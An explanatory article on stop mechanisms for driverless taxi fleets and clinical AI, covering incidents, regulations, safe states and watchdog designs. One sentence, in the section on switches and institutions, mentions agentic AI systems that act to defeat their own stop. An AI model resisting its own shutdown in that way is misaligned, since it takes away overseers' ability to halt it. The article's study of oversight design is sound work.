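# Stop mechanisms for autonomous vehicle fleets and clinical AI, by vehicle, fleet, patient and model version

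## What a stop mechanism is and what its scope means

A stop mechanism, popularly called a "kill switch", is any means of ending or suspending what an AI system is doing, together with the people who use it and the rules they follow. The scope of a stop is the set of running systems it affects, such as one driverless car, every driverless car in a city, one patient's insulin pump, or every running copy of a faulty program. The instruction "switch it off" doesn't specify that scope, so whoever stops a robotaxi or a piece of hospital software also has to decide which systems to include.

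### A robotaxi and a sepsis alert

In May 2026 Elliot Slade and his fiancé were riding back to San Francisco on Highway 101 in a driverless taxi run by Alphabet's Waymo. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Slade recounts that the car reached a construction zone, tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car followed, and Slade remembers shouts of "Stop Waymo". The taxi eventually left the work zone, took an exit and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

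If the officer had been able to cut the car's power, the stopped car would still have endangered road workers in the closed lane or other road users in the next lane, with its passengers still inside. Records showed seven cases of the problem on Bay Area roads in a single day that month, so stopping only Slade's taxi would have left the same software driving the other cars.

The hospital case concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that clinicians try to catch early. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-record company Epic, computes a risk score for each patient from vital signs, laboratory values and other data in the record. It recalculates the score every 15 minutes, according to MedCity News (2021), and each hospital picks the score that triggers an alert. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

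The nurses had a point about the volume of alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before, the model produced 953 alerts a day among 10,159 patients. Three weeks after, it produced 1,363 a day among 6,634. The study did not check the model's accuracy. The extra alerts may well have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

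At Michigan, "off" could have meant hiding the alerts while the scores kept running in the background, raising the threshold, or ending the calculation altogether. With any of these, the work of spotting sepsis would fall back on nurses and doctors during a pandemic. The hospital's decision applied only there, though Fierce Healthcare reported that hundreds of US hospitals used the same feature.

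### How the systems are deployed

Each car in a robotaxi fleet carries its own automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. The ADS reads the sensors and steers, brakes and accelerates. A control centre assigns cars to riders and sets the roads and areas they may use. The cars receive new software through over-the-air updates, which are sent by wireless network.

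Remote assistance lets people help a car from a distance without steering it directly. Waymo (2024) describes it as mostly question and answer. For example, a car that meets an odd arrangement of cones sends a query, and a staff member looks at live camera feeds and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, then replies. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for roughly every 43. They work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only the company's US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle.

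Network delay and staffing limit what a remote stop can do. Waymo gives the median one-way delay between car and agent as about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about seven metres in 250 milliseconds, before an agent has even read its question, so emergency braking has to happen on board. Seventy agents also cannot quickly stop 3,000 cars one at a time. A fleet stop therefore has to be a single command to many vehicles, which requires a working network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic when a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 took out traffic signals and mobile networks.

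Clinical AI comes in more varied forms. A closed-loop device measures a patient's state and adjusts treatment by itself. In an automated insulin pump, a sensor reads glucose, an algorithm works out the dose and the pump delivers it, day and night and usually at home. Clinical decision support, such as the Epic model, gives clinicians predictions, alerts or recommendations and leaves the action to them. Diagnostic software takes a scan or a slide and returns a finding, such as a suspected bleed on a head CT. Decision support and diagnostic tools often connect to the electronic health record, and one installation may serve every patient in the building. The off switch may therefore be a setting in the record system that a nurse at the bedside can't access.

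### The parts of a stop

A stop has four parts. The trigger is the event or evidence that starts it. The authority is the person or body entitled to order it. The command path is the route by which the order reaches the running system. The resulting state should be safe, meaning it poses acceptably low risk to the people who depend on the system or are near it.

California's action against Waymo in November 2026 had all four parts. It was triggered when three of the company's cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and another tried the next day to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The authority was the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The command path was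 a change to the company's deployment permit on 11 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), which Waymo then had to turn into limits on where its cars drove. In the resulting state, the fleet kept carrying passengers on surface streets.

Slade's ride in May lacked an effective command path. The officer behind the taxi could see the trigger for a stop and had the authority to order one, but shouting is a poor way to send that order to a driverless vehicle.

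### Scope as a selection rule

A stop's scope is a condition that each running system either meets or fails. The condition can refer to a vehicle's identity, its operator, its location, the type of road, the patient, the hospital or the model version. A model version is one identifiable combination of model weights, code, settings and supporting data. Joining two conditions with "and" narrows the scope, while "or" widens it.

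| Selection rule | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| This vehicle | One car | Every other car, including those with the same fault |
| Any driverless vehicle **and** inside this emergency zone | Driving in the zone by every operator's cars | The same cars elsewhere |
| Waymo **and** California **and** freeway | Driverless freeway trips in one state | Street rides; freeway trips in other states |
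| Waymo **and** freeway | Driverless freeway trips in every market | Street rides |
| This patient **and** this pump | One person's automated dosing | Other patients' pumps |
| This health system **and** sepsis alerts | Alerts on its own wards | The same model at other hospitals |
| Version X, anywhere | Every copy of that version | Sites and vehicles on other versions |

Most of these rules have been used. Under California's 2026 regulations, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, according to Sierra Daily News. The company must direct its fleet accordingly within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Both freeway rules date from November 2026. The DMV's order applied only in California, but Waymo then also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami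 and Austin, its other freeway markets.

The set of vehicles under a stop rule can change by the minute. A freeway rule applies to a taxi only between the on-ramp and the exit, and a rule for an older software version covers fewer cars as an update spreads through the fleet.

A rule is also useless if the operator cannot sort its systems by the attribute the rule uses. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives an example from outside transport and medicine. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic had no way to separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

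### Pauses, overrides, rollbacks and recalls

A pause is a stop that is meant to be temporary. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* describes one from May 2026, when Waymo halted freeway trips to update its software but kept its street service open. Freeway trips resumed later in the year and stopped again in November. The word can mislead when applied to vehicles, because a car that pauses in a live lane has not necessarily reached a safe state, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in a post for Stanford CIS. Retirement is a permanent stop, and anyone who depended on the system needs a replacement.

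An override replaces a single decision or temporarily takes over the task, but leaves the system in service. The Almanac reports that a highway patrol officer had to take over from a Waymo with one passenger aboard when a grass fire closed Interstate 280 at Woodside, California. Police were escorting stranded drivers back the wrong way to an exit. A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert also overrides the model, which will produce a new score within 15 minutes.

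A rollback returns a system to an earlier version. The system keeps running with its older behaviour, so a rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault.

Legally, a recall is a formal correction or removal of a defective product, and the correction may be only a software update. A recall can therefore cover a very large number of vehicles without stopping any of them. This is the term most likely to confuse, because in ordinary speech it suggests that a product leaves service. Waymo recalled its robotaxis on 20 November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company handles this with an update and the taxis stay on the road. According to Perez, Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023 over its Autosteer feature worked the same way.

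Even a complete stop acts only on the system it reaches. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to, because people and other systems may already have acted on the component's output. For example, shutting off a sepsis model does not cancel the antibiotics that a doctor ordered an hour earlier because of its alert.

### The switch and the institution around it

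Perez argues that a switch only makes stopping possible, and that stopping is a practice which institutions have to organise. His plainest evidence comes from an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of it and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign urging riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference, but the first shows that a working button does not ensure that anyone will press it.

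Perez analyses any stop along four dimensions. Technical affordances cover what can be halted, how quickly and with what side effects. Interruption authority covers who may stop what. Epistemic triggers are the evidence sufficient to justify a stop, and epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts. Standing is easy to overlook in an engineering description. At Michigan, nurses' complaints counted as grounds for a pause before anyone had published a figure on alert volume.

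He then sorts stops into paradigms. An escalator has a simple stop. The hazard is visible, anyone may press the button, and halting is generally safe. A process plant needs a sequenced stop because it holds heat, pressure and reactive material that an abrupt halt can release. Trained operators and automatic protections therefore shut it down in a fixed order. A railway has a networked stop because halting one train changes what the trains around it can safely do. On London's trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides where to halt. The drawback of this design showed at Holland Park in 2013, when smoke filled a carriage, passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

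Cutting the power to a parked robotaxi would hurt nobody, but a moving one needs a controlled halt. It has to slow down, get clear of traffic, stop and let its passengers out, in that order. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes a category 0 stop, which removes power immediately, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt before removing power.

A fleet resembles the railway in that its cars share the streets with each other and with fire engines, and the passenger or officer who sees the danger is seldom the person who can send the stop command. But nothing on a city street holds back the traffic behind a stalled taxi the way railway signals hold back the trains behind a stalled one. A software fault in one robotaxi is also probably in all of them, whereas the smoking motor at Holland Park belonged to one train. Aviation is a better precedent for a shared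 fault. When the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order covered every aircraft of that model flown by US operators or in US airspace, and let those already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing".

Hospitals use more than one type of stop. Turning off decision support is mechanically as simple as stopping the escalator, but staff who have come to rely on the alerts must know that they are gone. A closed-loop device needs a shutdown sequence like the plant's, because the patient still needs treatment when the algorithm halts and somebody has to be ready to give it. Control is also divided. Michigan could silence the alerts on its own wards, but only Epic could have changed the model for every hospital. Perez finds the same division in his fourth paradigm, agentic AI, where the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop only part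 of a system. That paradigm also covers systems that act to defeat their own stop, which neither Waymo's cars nor the sepsis model did.

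## The state in which a stopped vehicle is left

The same stopped driverless car can be safe or dangerous depending on what surrounds it. It endangers almost nobody in an empty car park. If it stops in the middle lane of a motorway, a driver coming up behind at 65 miles an hour can take a second and a half to react, and travels about 44 metres in that time before starting to brake.

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, use "safe state" to mean a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". They distinguish this from the minimal risk condition, the older engineering term for the stable, stopped condition a car reaches when it can't or shouldn't finish a trip.

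A stopped car is in a safe state if its risk in the circumstances is no higher than the most people are prepared to accept. The minimal risk condition is the state with the lowest risk that the car can still reach. For a car with failed steering on a motorway without a shoulder, that may be a stop in the lane, with a risk far above the acceptable level. Kröger and Brettin (2026) also note in *Automated vehicles* that the lowest risk available at that moment may still be too high.

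Somebody also has to set T, with little help from the law. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but as Perez notes, such provisions rarely specify what counts as one.

How a car stops matters as well as where. Several members of Brettin's team had earlier simulated a remotely driven car losing its connection on a city street and braking in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and judged straight-line braking unsafe under their assumptions.

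Roadworks make it harder to stop a car safely. Suppose a remote driver is steering a car through a construction site outside its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for). If the connection fails halfway, the remote driver can't stop the car properly, and the automated system isn't designed to work there. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still bring itself to an adequate stop, using a separate system built for that purpose. This would rule out remote operation in some of the places where it is most useful, but the car would never depend on a radio link to stop safely.

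### The mitigated risk condition in the UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving, in two matching texts: UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the stable state to which an automated driving system brings a vehicle when it cannot continue. "Mitigated" is a weaker term than "minimal", since a car can reduce a risk without minimizing it.

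A British working paper lists reasons a car may have to enter this condition, including collisions, faults, leaving the operational design domain, a human who fails to take over, and remote termination (somebody outside the vehicle disabling its automated driving), according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the negotiators' documents. Some automated features rely on a "fallback user", a person in the vehicle who can take the wheel. A robotaxi has no such person and must stop itself. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body, states that both kinds of feature should aim to stop in a safe location while obeying traffic rules once they leave their design conditions.

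The rules set out when a car must reach the mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. A proposed passage in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, fills in some of this. The car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights. It may be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. A live lane and a parking spot therefore both qualify, despite the difference in risk. Canada has since proposed requiring the ADS to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it, which would make choosing where to stop part of the car's task.

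The rules also give a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared (m/s²) for this fallback. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed a month before the vote, put the figure in a table annexed to the draft Global Technical Regulation. An earlier draft listed it in brackets as a threshold, which is not necessarily a limit on braking. Under the older UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane-keeping, however, a car should aim to keep its deceleration below 4 m/s² during such a stop.

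Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 4 m/s², a car going 65 miles an hour needs about 106 metres and seven seconds to stop, and at 30 miles an hour about 22 metres and three seconds. Braking twice as hard halves the distance and the time. A gentle stop gives the driver behind more time to react, but it also keeps a possibly faulty car moving for longer.

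Manufacturers must report when an ADS fails to achieve a necessary mitigated risk condition. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that this duty does not cover a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, a term the regulation leaves undefined, or one that reaches it after conflicts with other road users. In July 2026 the group drafting the guidance added, as an example of a reportable failure, an ADS that does not move to a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. The group also removed the provisions on the chosen stopping place and postponed to the next phase the question of what to do when that place contributes to a collision. A manufacturer could therefore have no failures to report under this heading while its cars regularly stopped in bad places, though separate rules may cover the resulting crashes.

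There is even less on what happens once the car has stopped. Under existing EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. Kröger and Brettin find no provision for a car that needs removing from the road while the cause remains. They collected nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, including flash ice, software errors and passengers' behaviour, and what should happen next depends on the reason. A car that stopped for fog can leave when the fog lifts, but one with a failed sensor may have to drive slowly to a better position or wait for a tow. A remote operator may have to make this choice just after being alerted, possibly while watching several other vehicles and with incomplete data.

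### Whether the UN rules are in force

As of 5 December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not in force. Press reports gave July 2026 as the date of its entry into force, probably because UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said at the time of the vote that the regulation would take effect in about a month. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls the text a draft. It will count as adopted, and enter into force on the same day, unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement object within the six months ending on 30 January 2027.

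The text seems unlikely to be blocked, since that would take objections from 13 of the agreement's 62 parties. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and approved the text unanimously. The secretary of the UN working party behind the rules expects them to take effect in January.

The Global Technical Regulation, by contrast, binds no carmaker until a country writes it into national law. The vote alone establishes it under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, each party is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, or to give written notice of why it can't. For now, NHTSA is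 updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with public comments open until July 2027. UN rules therefore don't require Waymo's American robotaxis to reach a mitigated risk condition.

The guidance document, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), has an even weaker status. It is a draft from May that gives explanations and examples but adds no obligations, and the forum isn't due to adopt it until March 2027. The references to the parking brake and hazard lights, and the list of resting places, all come from this guidance.

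### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A crash in San Francisco three years earlier had already shown that a sensible rule about where a car should stop can be dangerous. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing Fifth Street at Market Street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. It then began to pull over towards the kerb, as it was designed to do after the kind of collision it had registered, and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

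The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the car had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them as a person, so its model of the scene included no reason to keep the car still.

Pulling over is usually the right thing to do. After a scrape with another car, it gets the passengers out of traffic and leaves the lane clear for an ambulance. Here, staying at the first halt would have been much safer than pulling over to the kerb, because of a fact that the software had missed. A rule that the car must confirm the cause of a stop has gone before it moves off might not have helped, since the software treated the first halt as a step on the way to its resting place. The UN reporting item on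 failed stops would not clearly cover the case either, because the car did come to rest and SAE's reading leaves out harm done on the way. The injury itself would fall under collision reporting.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October. The agency considered the cars unsafe for public roads and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, since the company had not told officials about the dragging when it met them the day after the crash. Cruise disputed that it had withheld the full video. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused driverless operations across the United States. In November it recalled 950 cars to change the collision software so that they would remain stationary after a similar crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

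### Lac-Mégantic and the work of staying stopped

Cruise's software moved a car that should have stayed stopped, whereas the train in the Lac-Mégantic disaster moved because nothing strong enough was holding it. On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set seven hand brakes and left the lead locomotive running to keep up the pressure in the air brakes. He had tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test couldn't show that the hand brakes alone were too weak.

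The locomotive then caught fire. Firefighters shut down its engine, which was the right response to the fire, and left once the fire was out and a railway employee had arrived. With the engine off, the air brakes slowly lost pressure. Shortly before one in the morning, the train began to roll. It ran about seven miles downhill, reached 65 miles an hour and derailed in the centre of the town, where the oil exploded and burned. Forty-seven people died. Canada's Transportation Safety Board concluded that the train had needed at least 17 hand brakes, and possibly 26.

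A running engine supplied much of the force that held the heavy, parked train on the slope, so switching the engine off removed one hazard but created a larger one. This is a good reason for the UN guidance to include the parking brake. A robotaxi on a San Francisco hill needs a brake that holds after the computer, battery or network stops working, and the person who shuts the car down needs to know which parts are still keeping it safe.

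### The case for always stopping

Many people find it obvious that stopping is the cautious choice when a machine may be faulty. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A system that may be faulty can do harm if it carries on.
2. A system that has stopped adds no risk of its own.
3. When in doubt, the cautious choice is the one with less risk.
4. So when in doubt, the cautious choice is to stop.

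The first premise is true, as Waymo's drive through the cones on Highway 101 showed, and the third is close to a definition of caution, but the second is false. A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle, as robotaxis in Wuhan did during an outage, and the train at Lac-Mégantic was dangerous because of its weight and the slope. People may also be relying on the system to keep going. Perez points out that an unwarranted escalator stop can injure the riders, and an insulin pump that stops leaves its user without insulin.

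In the Cruise crash, the woman would not have been dragged if the car had stayed still. This supports staying still after a collision on a city street when somebody might be under the car, since blocking a lane does little harm compared with dragging a person. On a freeway at night, however, the same rule could leave passengers sitting in front of traffic that has no time to stop.

The argument works only if the second premise is replaced with a comparison, namely that stopping here, in this way, carries less risk than anything else the system can still do. This will often be true on a slow street. Engineers can work out some of these comparisons before a car is sold, but the rest depend on what the car, or the person ordering the stop, can find out at the time.

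## Stopping one vehicle

The order to stop a single driverless car can come from the car's own fault monitor, a passenger, the company's remote staff, or a police officer or firefighter at the scene. As a last resort, someone can cut the car's power. These routes differ most in whether they still work after the driving software has failed, which is often why a stop is needed.

| Route | Who acts | What signal travels | If the driving software has crashed |
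|---|---|---|---|
| Fault monitor | Nobody; the process is automatic | A missing status message, then a brake command inside the car | Works if the monitor and brake command run separately |
| Passenger's button | A passenger | A request to pull over | The request has no effect |
| Remote staff | An employee at a control centre | A message over the mobile network | Advice has no effect; a stop command works only if a separate program receives it |
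| Officer at the scene | Police or firefighters | Gestures, a phone call, or hands on the controls | Gestures have no effect; manual control works if it bypasses the software |
| Physical disconnection | A firefighter or mechanic | None; the circuit opens | Works, but only on a car that is standing still |

### Watchdogs and heartbeats

A crashed program can't send an error message. Engineers therefore make each program send a short signal, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals for as long as it runs, and they treat silence as the alarm. A watchdog is the program or circuit that times these signals. In a car with a heartbeat every 20 milliseconds, the sequence could run like this:

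1. The control program, which works out steering and braking, sends a heartbeat every 20 milliseconds.
2. Each heartbeat resets the watchdog's timer to 50 milliseconds.
3. The control program crashes and the heartbeats stop.
4. The timer reaches zero, and the watchdog marks the program as failed.
5. A supervising program looks up the response to that failure, such as a gentle stop or full braking.
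6. Another program, which doesn't depend on the crashed one, sends the command to the brakes.

The time limit is a compromise. At 65 miles an hour (29 metres per second), a car covers about a metre and a half in 50 milliseconds. A much shorter limit would save some of that distance, but the car would then brake whenever a program that was working properly ran slightly late.

A heartbeat shows only that a program is running. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes the safety software of a full-size driverless race car and separates three kinds of fault. A program may stop running, its data may be bad or missing, or it may run normally and produce unsafe behaviour. A heartbeat would not have helped in the Cruise crash, where the software was running but had misclassified the collision.

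Catching bad data requires other checks. One common method compares several sensors and accepts the reading that most of them agree on, but Harder and colleagues couldn't use it because their car had too few sensors and the race rules forbade adding any. Their software can switch to a more reliable data source where one exists, and it stops the car if necessary.

### Three grades of stop

*Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the stop logic of the Technical University of Munich team's driverless race cars. The software consists of 52 small programs. Each one checks its inputs for missing, corrupted or late data and regularly reports its condition as OK, WARN, ERROR or STALE. STALE means the program can no longer produce anything useful. A watchdog marks a program STALE if it crashes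 and stops reporting. A state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of states by fixed rules, then selects normal driving or one of three stops.

The car makes a safe stop after a lesser fault, such as the loss of contact with the team's base station or the failure of a non-critical program. Its target speed drops to zero, and it slows down with all its remaining software running, so it can still steer around an obstacle.

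The car makes an emergency stop when its control program no longer receives valid trajectories (planned paths with speeds), or when the car can't follow its current one. The planning software calculates an emergency trajectory alongside every normal one, and the control program always stores the last valid emergency trajectory. If planning fails, the car already has a path for braking as hard as it can. But it accepts no new trajectories while following that path, so it can't respond to changes on the road, such as a pedestrian stepping out. From 29 metres per second, braking at 8 metres per second squared (m/s²), this period lasts about 3.6 seconds.

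A hard emergency occurs when the car loses something it can't drive without. The triggers are a crash of the control program or of the program that estimates the car's position and motion, a large sideways departure from the planned line, and a failure to locate the car. The car then brakes at a preset pressure and steers straight ahead.

Steering straight is a reasonable last resort on a racetrack, but less so on a motorway bend. The same braking from 29 metres per second takes about 53 metres. On a curve with a radius of 500 metres, a car that goes straight for that distance ends up about 2.8 metres outside its path, enough to put it in the next lane or against the barrier. Each grade needs less working software than the one before and gives less control over where the car ends up.

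The hard emergency stop runs through a "vehicle gate", a program separate from the control program. The gate brakes when the state machine requests it or when driving commands stop arriving, so if the control program crashes, the car brakes even if the state machine has also failed. The separation would not help if the gate and the control program ran on the same computer and it lost power.

The team found a fault in this arrangement during testing on the Yas Marina Formula 1 circuit in Abu Dhabi. The software that reads the satellite receiver and motion sensors crashed, so the car could no longer determine its position. The position estimator reported STALE, the control program immediately did the same, and driving commands stopped. The state machine, which updates every 20 milliseconds, should have requested a hard emergency at its next update, but a programming error meant it took two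 updates. The vehicle gate then requested more than 40 bar of brake pressure. Sagmeister and colleagues calculate that without the error the brakes could have come on about 20 milliseconds after the first failure.

The car travels an extra metre and a half during one extra update at 75 metres per second, the speed for which the team designs its software. That distance is small, and the car did brake. The error is still a good example of how a fault in stop software can go unnoticed. Ordinary laps would never have revealed it, because the state machine takes that path only after a critical failure.

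The gate also accepts commands from a person with a joystick, who can cut the throttle and apply the brakes. This covers faults that heartbeats miss, because a person can see the car heading for another one while every program reports OK. But the person has to be watching, and nobody continuously watches each car in a fleet of thousands of robotaxis on public roads.

### Passengers and remote staff

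A passenger in a Waymo can press a button to ask the car to pull over. This works well in ordinary circumstances, such as when a passenger feels ill, because the driving software looks for a suitable place to stop. It is much less useful when that software is the problem. In the construction zone on Highway 101, the same software that drove Elliot Slade's taxi through the cones would have had to choose where to stop.

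A button that braked immediately would avoid this dependence, but it would also let any frightened or drunk passenger stop a car in the fast lane. A robotaxi could instead alert remote staff, as the alarm on a London train alerts the driver between stations, though this would add some delay.

Remote staff often start helping a car after it sends them a query. If the car's software fails to recognise a lane closure, the car may enter the lane without sending one, and staff then have no reason to look at its cameras until somebody phones.

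*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) defines event-based remote driving as a person taking over the driving for a limited time or stretch of road and then handing it back to the ADS. A remote driver can brake the car directly, but needs a working connection until the car has stopped. A stop command needs the connection only until the car receives it, because equipment on board can then do the braking.

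Remote commands are clearer in driverless racing than on public roads. In the competition that Harder and colleagues describe, race control sends flags to the cars by radio. A yellow flag limits them to 65 miles an hour on the track, a black flag orders a car back to the pits, and a red flag orders an immediate stop. A purple flag shuts off the engine after a crash or spin, to prevent further damage. So race control can choose how a car stops, but the flags work only if the car's software carries them out. Teams can also send emergency commands from a computer in the pits, though they may not drive the car from there.

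### Remote termination in the UN rules

UN Regulation No. 185 provides for remote termination but contains little on other forms of remote help. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises a proposal from WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick. WMG counted 19 references to remote activities in the draft regulation, which defined only remote termination.

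The negotiators also had trouble with that provision. SAE proposed a clarification on 4 December 2025, and GlobalAutoRegs lists an Australian proposal to clarify the provisions on the same subject, dated 22 December and in its third revision.

"Remote termination" could describe two different events. In one, the ADS receives an order to bring the car to a mitigated risk condition, and automated driving ends when the car has stopped. In the other, the ADS switches off immediately. In a robotaxi at 65 miles an hour, that would leave the car uncontrolled unless a separate system took over the braking. The controlled stop better fits the British working paper, which lists remote termination among the reasons for entering a mitigated risk condition.

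A controlled stop is much the safer of the two in traffic, but the command then depends on the system that somebody is trying to shut down. In a good design, the ADS would carry out the stop if it could, and an independent brake controller would take over if the car hadn't begun to slow down within a set time. The Munich car's vehicle gate does something similar when driving commands stop arriving.

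In April 2026 WMG asked the UN negotiators to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention in the next version of the regulation, and to state which of them the regulation covers. WMG offered definitions developed with a forthcoming international standard, ISO 26361. A proposed change to the UNECE guidance document is more modest. It would replace an explanation that the negotiators could not agree on definitions with a statement that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both mean help with tactical functions, such as deciding when to change lanes, while the ADS continues to do all the driving. On this reading, an employee who intervenes remotely hasn't taken control of the car, and only remote termination ends the automated driving.

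### Remote intervention in Europe

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It uses the term "remote intervention operator" for a person who supports the vehicle from outside it. If a manufacturer's safety concept relies on such a person, the vehicle must provide views of the cabin and the surroundings, as Kröger and Brettin explain. The operating manual must also contain instructions for taking over after a stop, but the regulation leaves the procedure to the manufacturer.

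National rules are more specific. In Germany, the remote operator checks the manoeuvres the ADS proposes for leaving a stop and approves one. If the stationary car requests an alternative, the operator must suggest one and may have to deactivate the ADS. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move a stopped car that the ADS can't move by itself.

In France, an operator carries out remote interventions and a separate supervisor checks that operators follow the procedures, according to the transport ministry's directorate DGITM (2024). The operator needs an authorisation and a driving licence for the type of vehicle.

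Most of these provisions concern getting a stopped car moving again, so they are less helpful to someone who needs to stop a car whose software reports no fault.

### Police, firefighters and the power supply

Police officers and firefighters can often see the danger better than the car's cameras or a remote employee, but they need a way to act on it. California's 2026 regulations require companies to give first responders access to a manual override and to answer their calls within 30 seconds.

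An override puts the car under an officer's direct control. It works when the mobile network is down, and it also works when the driving software has crashed if the engineers have kept the two separate. The highway patrol officer who took over a Waymo during the grass fire at Woodside did not have to explain the fire to a call centre. But an officer has to reach the controls, so an override is useful only on a car that has stopped or is barely moving. A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals needs another form of manual control.

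The override may be more useful for moving a car after it has stopped than for stopping it. The Munich team rarely uses its joystick during tests, but has found that it can move a stranded race car off the track without a tow. A fire crew blocked by a stalled robotaxi also needs to move the car without a tow.

Officers can phone the company when they can't board a car. An employee has to answer, confirm that the caller is a first responder, identify the right car among several that look the same, and send the command. Confirming the caller's identity takes time, but without that check anybody with the number could stop a taxi. The override has a similar problem, since a thief may also be able to use a mechanism that any officer can use quickly.

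Cutting a car's power requires no software or network. Many electric cars have a marked cable loop that firefighters can cut to isolate the high-voltage battery. This is a sensible precaution after a crash, when the car is already stationary, but it can't be used to stop a moving car because the crew can't reach the loop. Given the Lac-Mégantic rail disaster, the crew should also check that the parking brake holds without power.

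### How far a car travels before it stops

Any delay before the brakes come on adds to the braking distance:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A vehicle travelling at 29 metres per second and braking at 4 m/s² needs about 105 metres to stop. Each second of delay before braking adds 29 metres, however good the brakes are.

| What starts the stop | Delay | Distance before braking | Total distance |
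|---|---|---|---|
| Fault monitor, after one 20-millisecond update | 0.02 seconds | 0.6 metres | 106 metres |
| Remote employee who is already watching | 2 seconds | 58 metres | 163 metres |
| First responder's call, answered after 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 870 metres | 975 metres |

The two seconds for the remote employee consist of a quarter of a second for the pictures to arrive, a second and a half for the employee to react, and a quarter of a second for the command to travel back. This is optimistic because it assumes the employee is looking at the right car at the right moment. The last row assumes that the command takes effect as soon as somebody answers.

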